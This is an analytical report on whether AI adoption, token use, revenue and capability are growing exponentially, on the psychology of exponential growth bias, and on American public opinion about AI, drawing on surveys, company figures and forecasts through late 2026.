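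Naam's claim is based on a four-month period, which is too short to distinguish between the possible growth rates. In four months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 2.2-fold, and one that doubles every 7.2 months grows 1.5-fold. After a year, the first would have grown tenfold and the second threefold. That difference would show up even in data as rough as OpenAI's, provided the mix of tasks stayed much the same.

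## Is the use of AI growing exponentially?

The number of people who use AI grew roughly exponentially until autumn 2025 and has mostly grown more slowly since, but the amount of work they give it is still growing several-fold each year. Use can spread quickly even if progress on real work is slow, because people can find AI useful long before it is dependable. An agent that fails most of a researcher's half-day tasks may still be useful for rewording an email.

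### How a new product spreads

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a simple model of how people take up a new product. Some respond to outside influence, such as advertising or the news, and others imitate people who already have the product. Let F(t) be the share of all eventual users who have adopted by time t. The chance per year that a remaining non-user adopts is then:

p + q·F(t)

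Here p is the strength of outside influence and q is the strength of imitation. Since the share still to adopt is 1 − F, adoption proceeds at this speed:

dF/dt = (p + q·F)(1 − F)

Suppose everyone in a town will eventually buy an air fryer, with p at 2% a year and q at 50% a year. The table shows the model's calculations for each year.

| Year | Own one at the start | Chance that a non-owner buys | New owners, as a share of the town | Growth in owners |
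|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 2% | |
| 3 | 5% | 4% | 4% | 86% |
| 5 | 15% | 10% | 8% | 54% |
| 8 | 46% | 25% | 14% | 29% |
| 10 | 73% | 38% | 10% | 14% |
| 12 | 90% | 47% | 5% | 5% |

Each remaining non-owner becomes steadily more likely to buy as more neighbours get an air fryer. For eight years this outweighs the shrinking number of non-owners, so sales rise. After that, too few non-owners are left and sales fall, even though a non-owner in year 12 is over 20 times as likely to buy as one in year 1. Total ownership therefore follows an S-curve.

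If p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic curve, with q as its growth rate. If q is zero, the curve is not S-shaped, and adoption is fastest on the first day. When both are above zero, percentage growth falls from the start, as the last column shows, so even the early part of the curve is only roughly exponential.

The model leaves out two things that matter for AI. Nobody in it stops using the product, though people do stop using chatbots. It also counts someone who uses the air fryer twice a year the same as someone who uses it every night.

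### ChatGPT's users

*OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) records figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showing that ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in late 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025. That is three doublings in 23 months, or one about every eight months. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI's total was 1.2 billion. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that a ChatGPT executive gave the same number in November. Growing by half in just under a year is equivalent to doubling about every 20 months.

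The counts in between show that growth slowed unevenly. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* reports 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, and CTV News reports 900 million in late February 2026. On 28 July The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI's target date.

| Period | Weekly users | Added per month | Doubling time at that pace |
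|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to March 2025 | 100 to 500 million | 24 million | 7 months |
| March to October 2025 | 500 to 800 million | 48 million | 9 months |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 to 900 million | 21 million | 28 months |
| February to July 2026 | 900 million to 1 billion | 20 million | 33 months |
| July to September 2026 | 1 to 1.2 billion | about 100 million | 8 months |

Monthly additions had halved by early 2026, which made the growth look like an S-curve past its inflection point, but they then jumped. A logistic curve through the counts for late 2023, October 2025 and September 2026 levels off at about 1.4 billion, but it fits the months in between badly. It gives 990 million for February 2026 and 1.15 billion for July, well above the actual counts.

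The last row is the least certain. OpenAI rounds the numbers it publishes, which matters a great deal over a period as short as two months, and its September total may cover more than ChatGPT. A real jump is also plausible, because OpenAI released GPT-6 that month. In the Bass model, a well-publicized release would temporarily raise p.

A shortage of people didn't cause the slow months, since ChatGPT's weekly users were still only about an eighth of the world's population. Some of the growth probably went to rivals instead. Gulf News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant hits 1 billion users* cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell below 50% in the first half of 2026. Growth in chatbot use as a whole therefore slowed less than ChatGPT's growth did.

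### Gemini's users, and what companies count

Google's chatbot app, Gemini, had 400 million monthly users in May 2025 and a billion by 11 August 2026. International Business Times' *Google's Gemini App Surpasses 1 Billion Monthly Users, Becoming Fastest-Growing Product Ever* (2026) lists the counts Google gave between those dates. The app gained about 47 million users a month up to October 2025 and about 37 million a month after that. These similar monthly gains are closer to linear than exponential growth, and the doubling time lengthened from seven and a half months to 15. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 Alphabet again described the count as past a billion, so the pace since August is unknown.

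These totals can't be added to ChatGPT's because many people use both apps and would be counted twice. Google also counts monthly users, while OpenAI usually counts weekly ones. Gulf News points out that OpenAI didn't specify weekly or monthly when it announced a billion active users in July. Companies also choose what to include. Google's billion leaves out AI Mode, the chatbot inside its search engine, which has more than a billion monthly users, according to The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever* (2026).

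Surveys count people instead of accounts and draw on a known population, but they rely on what respondents remember and what they think of as AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which tracks adoption surveys, warns that self-reports may miss AI built into other tools. For example, someone who reads the AI summary above her search results every day could truthfully say that she has never used a chatbot. Most surveys also cover a single country, while the companies' counts are worldwide and can keep rising after growth in the United States slows.

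### Faster than the PC and the internet?

The claim that AI has spread faster than earlier technologies comes largely from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they measured each technology's adoption from the launch of its first mass-market product. Two years after ChatGPT came out, about 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI, which produces text, images or other material. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and the personal computer about 20% after three. At work, though, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the PC.

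Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, objects that such figures count one-off use as adoption. A family that bought a PC in 1984 spent well over a thousand dollars and probably meant to use it, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free in a minute and never return. The polling firm YouGov found that 63% of people had used AI at some time but only 23% used it regularly.

The objection weakens the comparison of levels more than it weakens the evidence of growth, but it does affect the choice of measure. The share of people who have ever used AI can hardly fall, so it will keep rising towards its ceiling even if many users lose interest. Only a measure of recent or regular use could show a decline.

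Bick and colleagues have repeated their survey every few months, and its US results look more like a straight line than an exponential. From August 2024 to November 2025, the share of adults using generative AI outside work rose from 36% to 50%, and the share of workers using it at work rose from 33% to 41%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). At those growth rates, use outside work would take over two and a half years to double, and use at work would take about four. Stanford's tracker puts the share of Americans using generative AI for either purpose at 62% in May 2026, which is already too high to double.

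Some analysts concluded in late 2025 that AI use at work had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cited a survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues, in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. In Bick and colleagues' data, the share who used it at work every day had risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year.

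The stall doesn't seem to have lasted, at least in the data from Bick and colleagues. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, notes that their work series grew fastest in its latest quarter, which ended in November 2025. Stanford's tracker now shows the figures from Bick and colleagues and from Gallup both approaching 50%, while Hartley and colleagues still report a decrease. Because these careful surveys of the same country disagree about whether use is rising or falling, none of them can settle whether growth is exponential.

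### Use by firms

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Allen reports that the share saying yes grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, a doubling time of about 16 months. Mint estimated that the share of employment at firms using AI then fell by a percentage point that autumn, to 11%, with a sharp fall among firms with more than 250 employees.

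That November the bureau stopped asking about AI used "in producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. A plumber who drafts invoices with ChatGPT might not have counted that under the old wording. The reported share rose, but because the question changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was growth in AI use.

Growth looks slow under the new wording. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, ending at 19.8%. The share rose among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. The rise suggests that the autumn dip was brief or specific to the old question. Between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. Such expectations have been fairly reliable.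 At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use matched that figure by the end of June.

The national figure is low largely because it counts tiny businesses the same as large ones. About 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with fewer than 20% of those with up to four. Weighting firms by employment raises the figure for last winter from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, AI use was already at 50% to 60%.

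Other surveys give far higher numbers. In a survey of senior executives at about 6,000 firms over the same winter, 78% of those in the United States said their company used some form of AI technology, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). In a US Chamber of Commerce survey of small businesses, use rose from 23% in 2023 to 58% in 2025 and 66% in 2026, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a rise from 56% in 2024 to 77% in 2025 and 86% in 2026 among graduates of Goldman Sachs' training programme for small businesses, who are not a typical group.

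These levels aren't comparable with the Census Bureau's, but each survey's results can be compared over time, and growth is slowing in both small-business surveys. The Chamber's figure rose by about 17 points a year up to 2025 and by 8 in the year after. Goldman's rose by 21 points and then by 9. Adoption seems to be well past the middle of its S-curve among keen businesses but has yet to start at the typical small firm.

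Executives don't expect many more firms to start using AI. In a mid-2026 survey included in Stanford's tracker, a net 4% of firms expected to start using it over the next three years. In most of the seven countries covered, executives forecast a fall in the use of generative AI. These forecasts don't point to exponential growth in the number of firms using AI, though executives may be poor judges of what AI will be able to do in 2029.

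### Frequency and depth of use

Firms that already use AI could use it much more. The Census Bureau paper found that 57% of them used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales or marketing. Only 15% of the businesses in Goldman's survey had built it fully into their core operations.

Individual use also has room to grow. Nearly 90% of Americans who use generative AI do so every week, but only a quarter use it every day, according to Stanford's tracker. Daily users are therefore about 15% of the population. The executives in the 6,000-firm survey used AI for an average of 1.4 hours a week. Less than a year earlier, the average was 0.9 hours.

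The hours people spend using AI don't capture the work they hand over to agents, since one person can start ten of them in a morning. A better measure of total use is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that models read and produce. A short word is usually one token.

Google's chief executive said in his speech *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) that Google handled 9.7 trillion tokens a month in spring 2024, 480 trillion a year later and 3,200 trillion in May 2026. The monthly total grew 50-fold in the first year and nearly sevenfold in the second, so the doubling time rose from about two months to just over four. The 50-fold rise was unlikely to last, because Google was then adding AI summaries to its search results, which generated tokens for people who had only typed in a search.

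Tokens sold to other companies are a better measure of deliberate use. Developers buy them through an API, which lets their software use a model. OpenAI's API handled about 200 million tokens a minute in late 2023, according to Willison's notes. OpenAI (2025) put the figure at 6 billion in October 2025, and in spring 2026 the company reported more than 15 billion. Traffic doubled about every five months over both periods.

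Google's API traffic started from a similar level, 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 (Google, 2025). It rose to 19 billion in May 2026 and nearly 32 billion in October 2026. The doubling time lengthened from a little under five months to about seven, but traffic still grew much faster than the number of users.

Token counts overstate how much useful work AI does. An agent fixing a program may reread the same files dozens of times, and each reading adds to the total. Falling prices also encourage developers to use tokens carelessly. If the typical task takes three times as many tokens as it did a year ago, a sevenfold increase in tokens means only about 2.3 times as many tasks.

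Growth is fastest inside the AI companies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. Google's internal use of AI for software development rose from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May. These figures show how much AI people can use when it suits their work and their employer pays for it. A quantity that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, so growth this fast has to be temporary.

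### Revenue

Revenue is harder to inflate than token counts, because customers have to think the product is worth its price. It also depends on how many users pay, which user counts don't show. In spring 2026 OpenAI had over 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so about one user in 18 had a subscription.

OpenAI's revenue grew fast until the autumn of 2026, then stopped growing. Expansión's *OpenAI no logra generar los ingresos que esperaba y enciende las alarmas* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose by about 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier.

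That was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, so the outlook must have been about $62 billion. Reaching it would have required growth equivalent to doubling every ten months.

Two months of flat revenue are a warning sign for OpenAI but only weak evidence about AI as a whole. The company calculates annualized revenue by adding income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so a few unusually busy or quiet weeks can distort the figure. Sales surged after GPT-6 came out in September, and GPT-6.2 then had a mixed reception. Customers can also switch to Anthropic, which now has more revenue than OpenAI, according to the same story.

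Worldwide AI revenue seems to have at least doubled in a year. In November 2025, Mint's article put it at about $50 billion a year. A year later, OpenAI's annualized revenue alone was about that much and Anthropic's was higher, so the two together probably exceeded $100 billion. However, annualized figures are higher than actual sales when a company is growing.

Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that revenue from Google's cloud business, which rents out computing power and AI models, grew by 82% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, revenue doubles every 14 months, though it includes plenty from ordinary data storage.

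Mint's article cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that AI revenue would need to reach about $650 billion a year by 2030 to justify the money going into data centres. Getting there from $50 billion in late 2025 would take 3.7 doublings, or one about every 16 months over five years. Revenue can therefore grow considerably more slowly than it has recently and still meet the target, but it can't stay flat for long.

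### Can the chips keep up?

Heavier use also requires more chips to run the models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates that the world's most modern Nvidia chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second if they all ran one large model. The range is so wide because requests vary in length. An agent that must keep a whole program in its context needs far more memory and computing power for each token it writes than a chatbot answering a short question.

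They estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, so the chips had spare capacity for short requests but perhaps not for long ones. The growth rates are more troubling, because demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold. If capacity were five times demand today, demand would overtake it in 18 months.

Epoch AI stresses that the demand figures are very uncertain. It inferred the tenfold growth from token counts such as Google's, which combine tokens from cheap small models and expensive large ones.

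Capacity to run agents has since turned out to be growing faster than that. In November, Epoch AI estimated that it had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The difference arises because newer chips are especially good at handling agents' long requests. At 4.6-fold growth, demand in the same example would take about 25 months to overtake capacity. Capacity growth could slow, though, once the newer chips make up most of the supply.

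If demand does outrun supply, Epoch AI expects the price of using the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic had already reduced customers' quotas at peak hours by May. During a shortage, total use would grow only as fast as new chips and more efficient models allow. If that rate is 3.4-fold to 4.6-fold a year, use would still double about every five and a half to seven months, so growth could slow without ending.

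### Which curves are bending

The table compares doubling times over two successive periods for each series long enough to allow it.

| Series | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 8 months (to October 2025) | 20 months (to September 2026) |
| Gemini's monthly users | 7.5 months (to October 2025) | 15 months (to August 2026) |
| All tokens at Google | 2 months (to May 2025) | just over 4 months (to May 2026) |
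| Google's API tokens | under 5 months (to May 2026) | 7 months (to October 2026) |
| OpenAI's API tokens | about 5 months (to October 2025) | about 5 months (to spring 2026) |

Only OpenAI's API traffic kept a steady doubling time, and its latest figure is more than half a year old. Two periods per series is very little evidence, and one popular release can change the result, as ChatGPT's jump in the summer of 2026 did. Still, the percentage growth rate is clearly falling for user numbers and for adoption in the United States, where most adults already use AI. It is falling for token counts too, but from such a high level that they still at least triple each year.

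Growth in total use will depend more and more on people who have already adopted AI. Between May 2025 and May 2026, Gemini's monthly users rose 2.25-fold while daily requests rose more than sevenfold, so requests per user roughly tripled. With that increase per user, total requests would have doubled about every seven months even if the app had gained no users.

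## Do people see exponential growth coming?

People who extrapolate by intuition usually expect compounding growth to follow something closer to a straight line, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. Forecasters who follow AI closely have also mostly underestimated its growth since early 2025, even though most of them expected it to be exponential, because the trend sped up.

### Guessing the next number

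In a 1975 experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so at that rate the index would reach about 22,000. Nine in ten participants guessed less than half that.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), describe the answers with a simple model. When the index really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people answer as if it grew by this factor:

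α·e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account, and α is their general willingness to name large numbers. For most participants, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With b = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.2, people would expect the index to grow 1.22-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold, and would answer about 400 instead of 22,000. That is less than the 613 they would get by adding the last year's gain of 93 five more times.

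In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same curve, and their answers got worse as the number of points increased. The table shows the answers their fitted model predicts for the series from 3 to 148, where the correct answer was about 8,100.

| Points shown | Students' typical answer | Simplest polynomial through the points |
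|---|---|---|
| 3 | 780 | 740 |
| 5 | 440 | 2,600 |
| 7 | 320 | 4,000 |

Jones (1984) argues in *Perception of inflation* that no answer is correct unless people know what kind of curve they are looking at, since a polynomial (a sum of powers of time) can pass through the same points. That could explain the answers of students who saw three points, but the answers of those who saw five or seven were far below the polynomial too (see the last column).

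Wagenaar and Timmers think that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same growth is shown with more numbers. If this also happens outside the laboratory, someone who follows every small AI release might expect less progress than someone who checks once a year.

People estimate exponential growth better when it is presented in other ways. Timmers and Wagenaar showed students the inverse of the series, as when a newspaper reports how much petrol a dollar buys instead of the price of petrol. The typical student then took account of more than half of the growth rate, and the best quarter got it about right. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponentials when the data were noisy.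 A logarithmic axis reduced the error.

### From estimates to decisions

The bias also appears in household finances. An investment of $10,000 at 7% a year grows to about $76,000 in 30 years, but a person who adds $700 for each year expects only $31,000 and has less reason to save. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that more-biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after accounting for many other differences. This is a correlation, so unmeasured differences could still explain part of it.

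*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, conducted in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of US coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

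In the second study, half the participants first read a short warning that many people make this mistake and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses improved, and they supported social distancing more than the others. But the warning was also alarming news, so it might have raised support for distancing even without improving their guesses.

The third study largely avoids that problem, because all participants read the current number of cases and the doubling time. They then estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead, but half of them first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. That half gave final estimates 173% higher than the other half's, and were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. A statistical analysis linked the extra support to the higher estimates. Chance alone would produce a difference in support this large about 2% of the time, so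 the result is suggestive but needs repeating.

### Forecasters who follow AI closely

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and she then wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

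Cotra changed her mind about the January forecast because ten months remained and the model had already solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The twelve-hour estimate was very uncertain and was not enough to show that the forecast was wrong.

Her first forecast shows little sign of exponential growth bias. It rises from 5 to 24 hours in the 13 months after Claude Opus 4.5's release, doubling about every six months. That is close to the 5.4-month doubling time METR had measured since 2023 on its old tasks. Someone who accounted for only a fifth of that growth rate, as the typical participant did in 1975, would have forecast about seven hours.

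Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with events. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September.

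Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a reasonable response to uncertainty. He had also failed to appreciate that a rise in a score from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and had treated it more like one from 10% to 12%. This second mistake resembles the bias in the experiments.

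Some forecasts were wrong for reasons unrelated to extrapolation. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous math problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The researchers had no steadily rising series to extrapolate from, so their error is little evidence of how people judge exponential growth.

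The AI Futures Project, best known for its *AI 2027* scenario of very fast progress, has revised its forecasts repeatedly. The April figures below come from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the November figures come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date in November.

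| Forecaster | Milestone | Old forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI matters more to a company's coding than all its human programmers | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | the same | early 2032 | mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest) | likely in 2027 (all authors) |
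| Sentinel, November 2026 | superhuman AI | 2031 | about 2028 |

The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The rows use different milestones, so dates can't be compared across rows.

If exponential growth bias explained these revisions, nearly all of them should bring the dates forward. But The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that the AI Futures Project had moved its dates back in December 2025 because progress was slower than in its scenario. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecasts in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The sharp revision in November followed METR's report on Anthropic, which drew on models that outsiders hadn't seen.

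In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi argues that many forecasters were correcting for an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He may be right, but being slow to believe a company with something to sell is a different error from misjudging how growth compounds. He also notes that a small change in an exponential's growth rate can greatly shift when it reaches a given level, so forecasters could revise a date by three years without changing their estimate of the rate much. Overall, an uncertain trend that sped up explains the forecasters' errors better than linear thinking does. Linear thinking may have played a larger part in the public's forecasts, but a lack of information about AI would produce the same pattern.

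### Extending the curve too far

The opposite error is to assume that exponential growth will continue after it has begun to slow. In their second study, Lammers and colleagues warned participants that the number of US coronavirus patients "doubles and keeps doubling every three days". That described the recent past well. The United States had about 200,000 known cases at the end of March 2020. At that rate, it would have had about 130 million by 28 April and more cases than people by early May. The actual count on 28 April was about one million.

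Extending the curve for those four weeks would therefore have given an answer 130 times too high. Lammers and colleagues made no forecast for late April, but a reader who took "keeps doubling" literally would have made this error. By comparison, the typical answer about the index in 1975 was about 55 times too low.

Growth slowed long before the virus ran out of people to infect, partly because people stayed at home. A useful warning can therefore turn out wrong as a forecast, because people act on it. For the same reason, knowing the upper limit isn't enough to predict when growth will slow.

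ChatGPT's user growth also slowed early. If its weekly users had kept doubling every eight months after October 2025, it would have had more than two billion by the end of September 2026, but OpenAI reported 1.2 billion.

Forecasts of AI capability have also been too high at times. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. This was a milder error than missing a bend in the trend, because progress stayed fast. By November, the same group calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had projected for five months later.

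The classic experiments can't detect over-extrapolation, because researchers tell participants to assume that nothing will stop the trend. Outside the laboratory, something usually stops it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all of the processes people describe as exponential have a limit, so an S-curve may fit better in the long run. Some of the caution that looks like bias in an experiment could therefore be sensible in ordinary life, although it can't justify underestimating cases that have already occurred.

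### Would concern lag behind the trend?

If people react to how large a problem looks and ignore how fast it is growing, they will become concerned late. Suppose a new kind of fraud doubles every year, and people start to worry when it affects 8% of households. Three years earlier it affected 1% and was growing just as fast. If the government then takes a year to act, the fraud will have reached 16%. Public concern about AI could likewise stay low while capability and use grow quickly, then rise when the effects become visible.

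Experiments support only part of this argument. The number experiments show that people underestimate growth, but don't measure worry. Ryan and Evers (2021) found that 77% of participants' predictions of future coronavirus cases were too low. They conclude that people probably underrated the threat, but only if people judge threats by such estimates.

The third study by Lammers and colleagues is the best evidence that people do, at least to some extent. But it measured support for a policy rather than concern, during an emergency when case numbers were in the news every day. Most people never see a comparable number for AI. Their concern may depend more on a friend who loses a job, a frightening story or a politician they trust. People can also worry about a danger long before it appears, so concern about AI could rise before its visible effects as easily as after them. A version of the third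 study about AI, in which everyone learns the same doubling time and half the participants work through the steps, would directly test the link between understanding growth and concern.

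## How much attention does the public pay to AI, and what has moved it?

About half of Americans say AI worries them more than it excites them, but only about one in a hundred names it as the country's most important problem. Concern rose sharply in 2023 and has changed little overall since, even though AI has become far more capable and more widely used. The biggest shift in public opinion in 2026 was against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, but concern about AI itself did not rise as much.

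### Searches, news and views

Search interest and news volume are the usual measures of attention. Google Trends scores search interest relative to its peak in a chosen period, which is set at 100. A score of 50 means half the search interest of the peak, but it doesn't show how many people were searching. News volume depends on what editors choose to publish, so it can double without anyone reading more.

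Views of individual posts are a rougher guide to attention, because a view can be a one-second glance and doesn't show that someone took the post in. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares posts by three people who left AI companies and warned about safety. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million in 48 hours. Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic in September 2026 passed 100 million within days, although more senior people had been giving similar warnings since 2023.

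Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,330 US adults interviewed between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 interviewed between 16 June and 19 July, mostly the same people. The share who had heard, read or seen "a great deal" or "a lot" about AI went from 45% to 43%, a change well within the margin of error. Self-reported attention didn't rise during those months, though a question that relies on memory could easily miss a brief surge around one story.

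### Concern when people are asked

The longest regular record comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organization in Washington. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest results come from a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, with a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited, with party figures from *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

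| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Nearly the whole increase happened in a single year. Most of it came from a drop in the share who felt equally concerned and excited, from 46% to 36%. The share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%.

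Overall concern about AI has been flat since 2023 because Democrats became 10 points more concerned and Republicans 10 points less. The changes were largest among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years of the series, but among younger adults it is still rising and has reached 55%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

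A second annual survey, by Gallup and Bentley University, shows a different pattern, with concern falling before it rose. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Concern has therefore risen markedly since 2025 but not since 2023. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell in the latest year, from 31% to 27%, after two years of slow improvement.

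Pew's series has no such dip in the middle, perhaps because the two questions measure different things. Gallup and Bentley ask people to judge AI's harm, and 52% chose the middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Pew asks how people feel about AI, and someone who has seen it do no harm so far could still be uneasy about its future.

Public concern about AI has barely changed as use has grown. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports another Pew finding, that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years. Over about the same period, the share who were more concerned than excited moved by one point. Heavy users are less pessimistic, though. In the Annenberg survey's summer wave, 29% of them expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the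 past month. That doesn't show that using AI reassures people, because those who dislike it may avoid it.

Americans were also more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*), so American polls are a poor guide to opinion worldwide.

### Ranking AI against other issues

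AI looks much less important when people have to compare it with other issues. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, an early 2026 presentation by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, ranks AI 29th of 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year, but the presentation doesn't give the size of the rise.

Even voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction seldom rank it among their top issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. So only about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 6% of all voters.

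The share of people naming AI is even lower when they can choose only one issue. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts which issue should be Congress's top priority. About 15 of them, or 1%, chose AI. Navigator's four earlier surveys didn't offer AI as an option, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Senior congressional staff expected little more interest from voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey conducted in the spring, 6% of them thought AI or data centres would be among the three issues that mattered most to Americans in the midterms.

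An issue's rank also depends on which other issues are listed, since leaving out issues that would rank above it can raise its position. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reports a September poll by Emerson College in which AI regulation came just behind immigration and petrol prices, far higher than 29th of 39.

### Problems people name themselves

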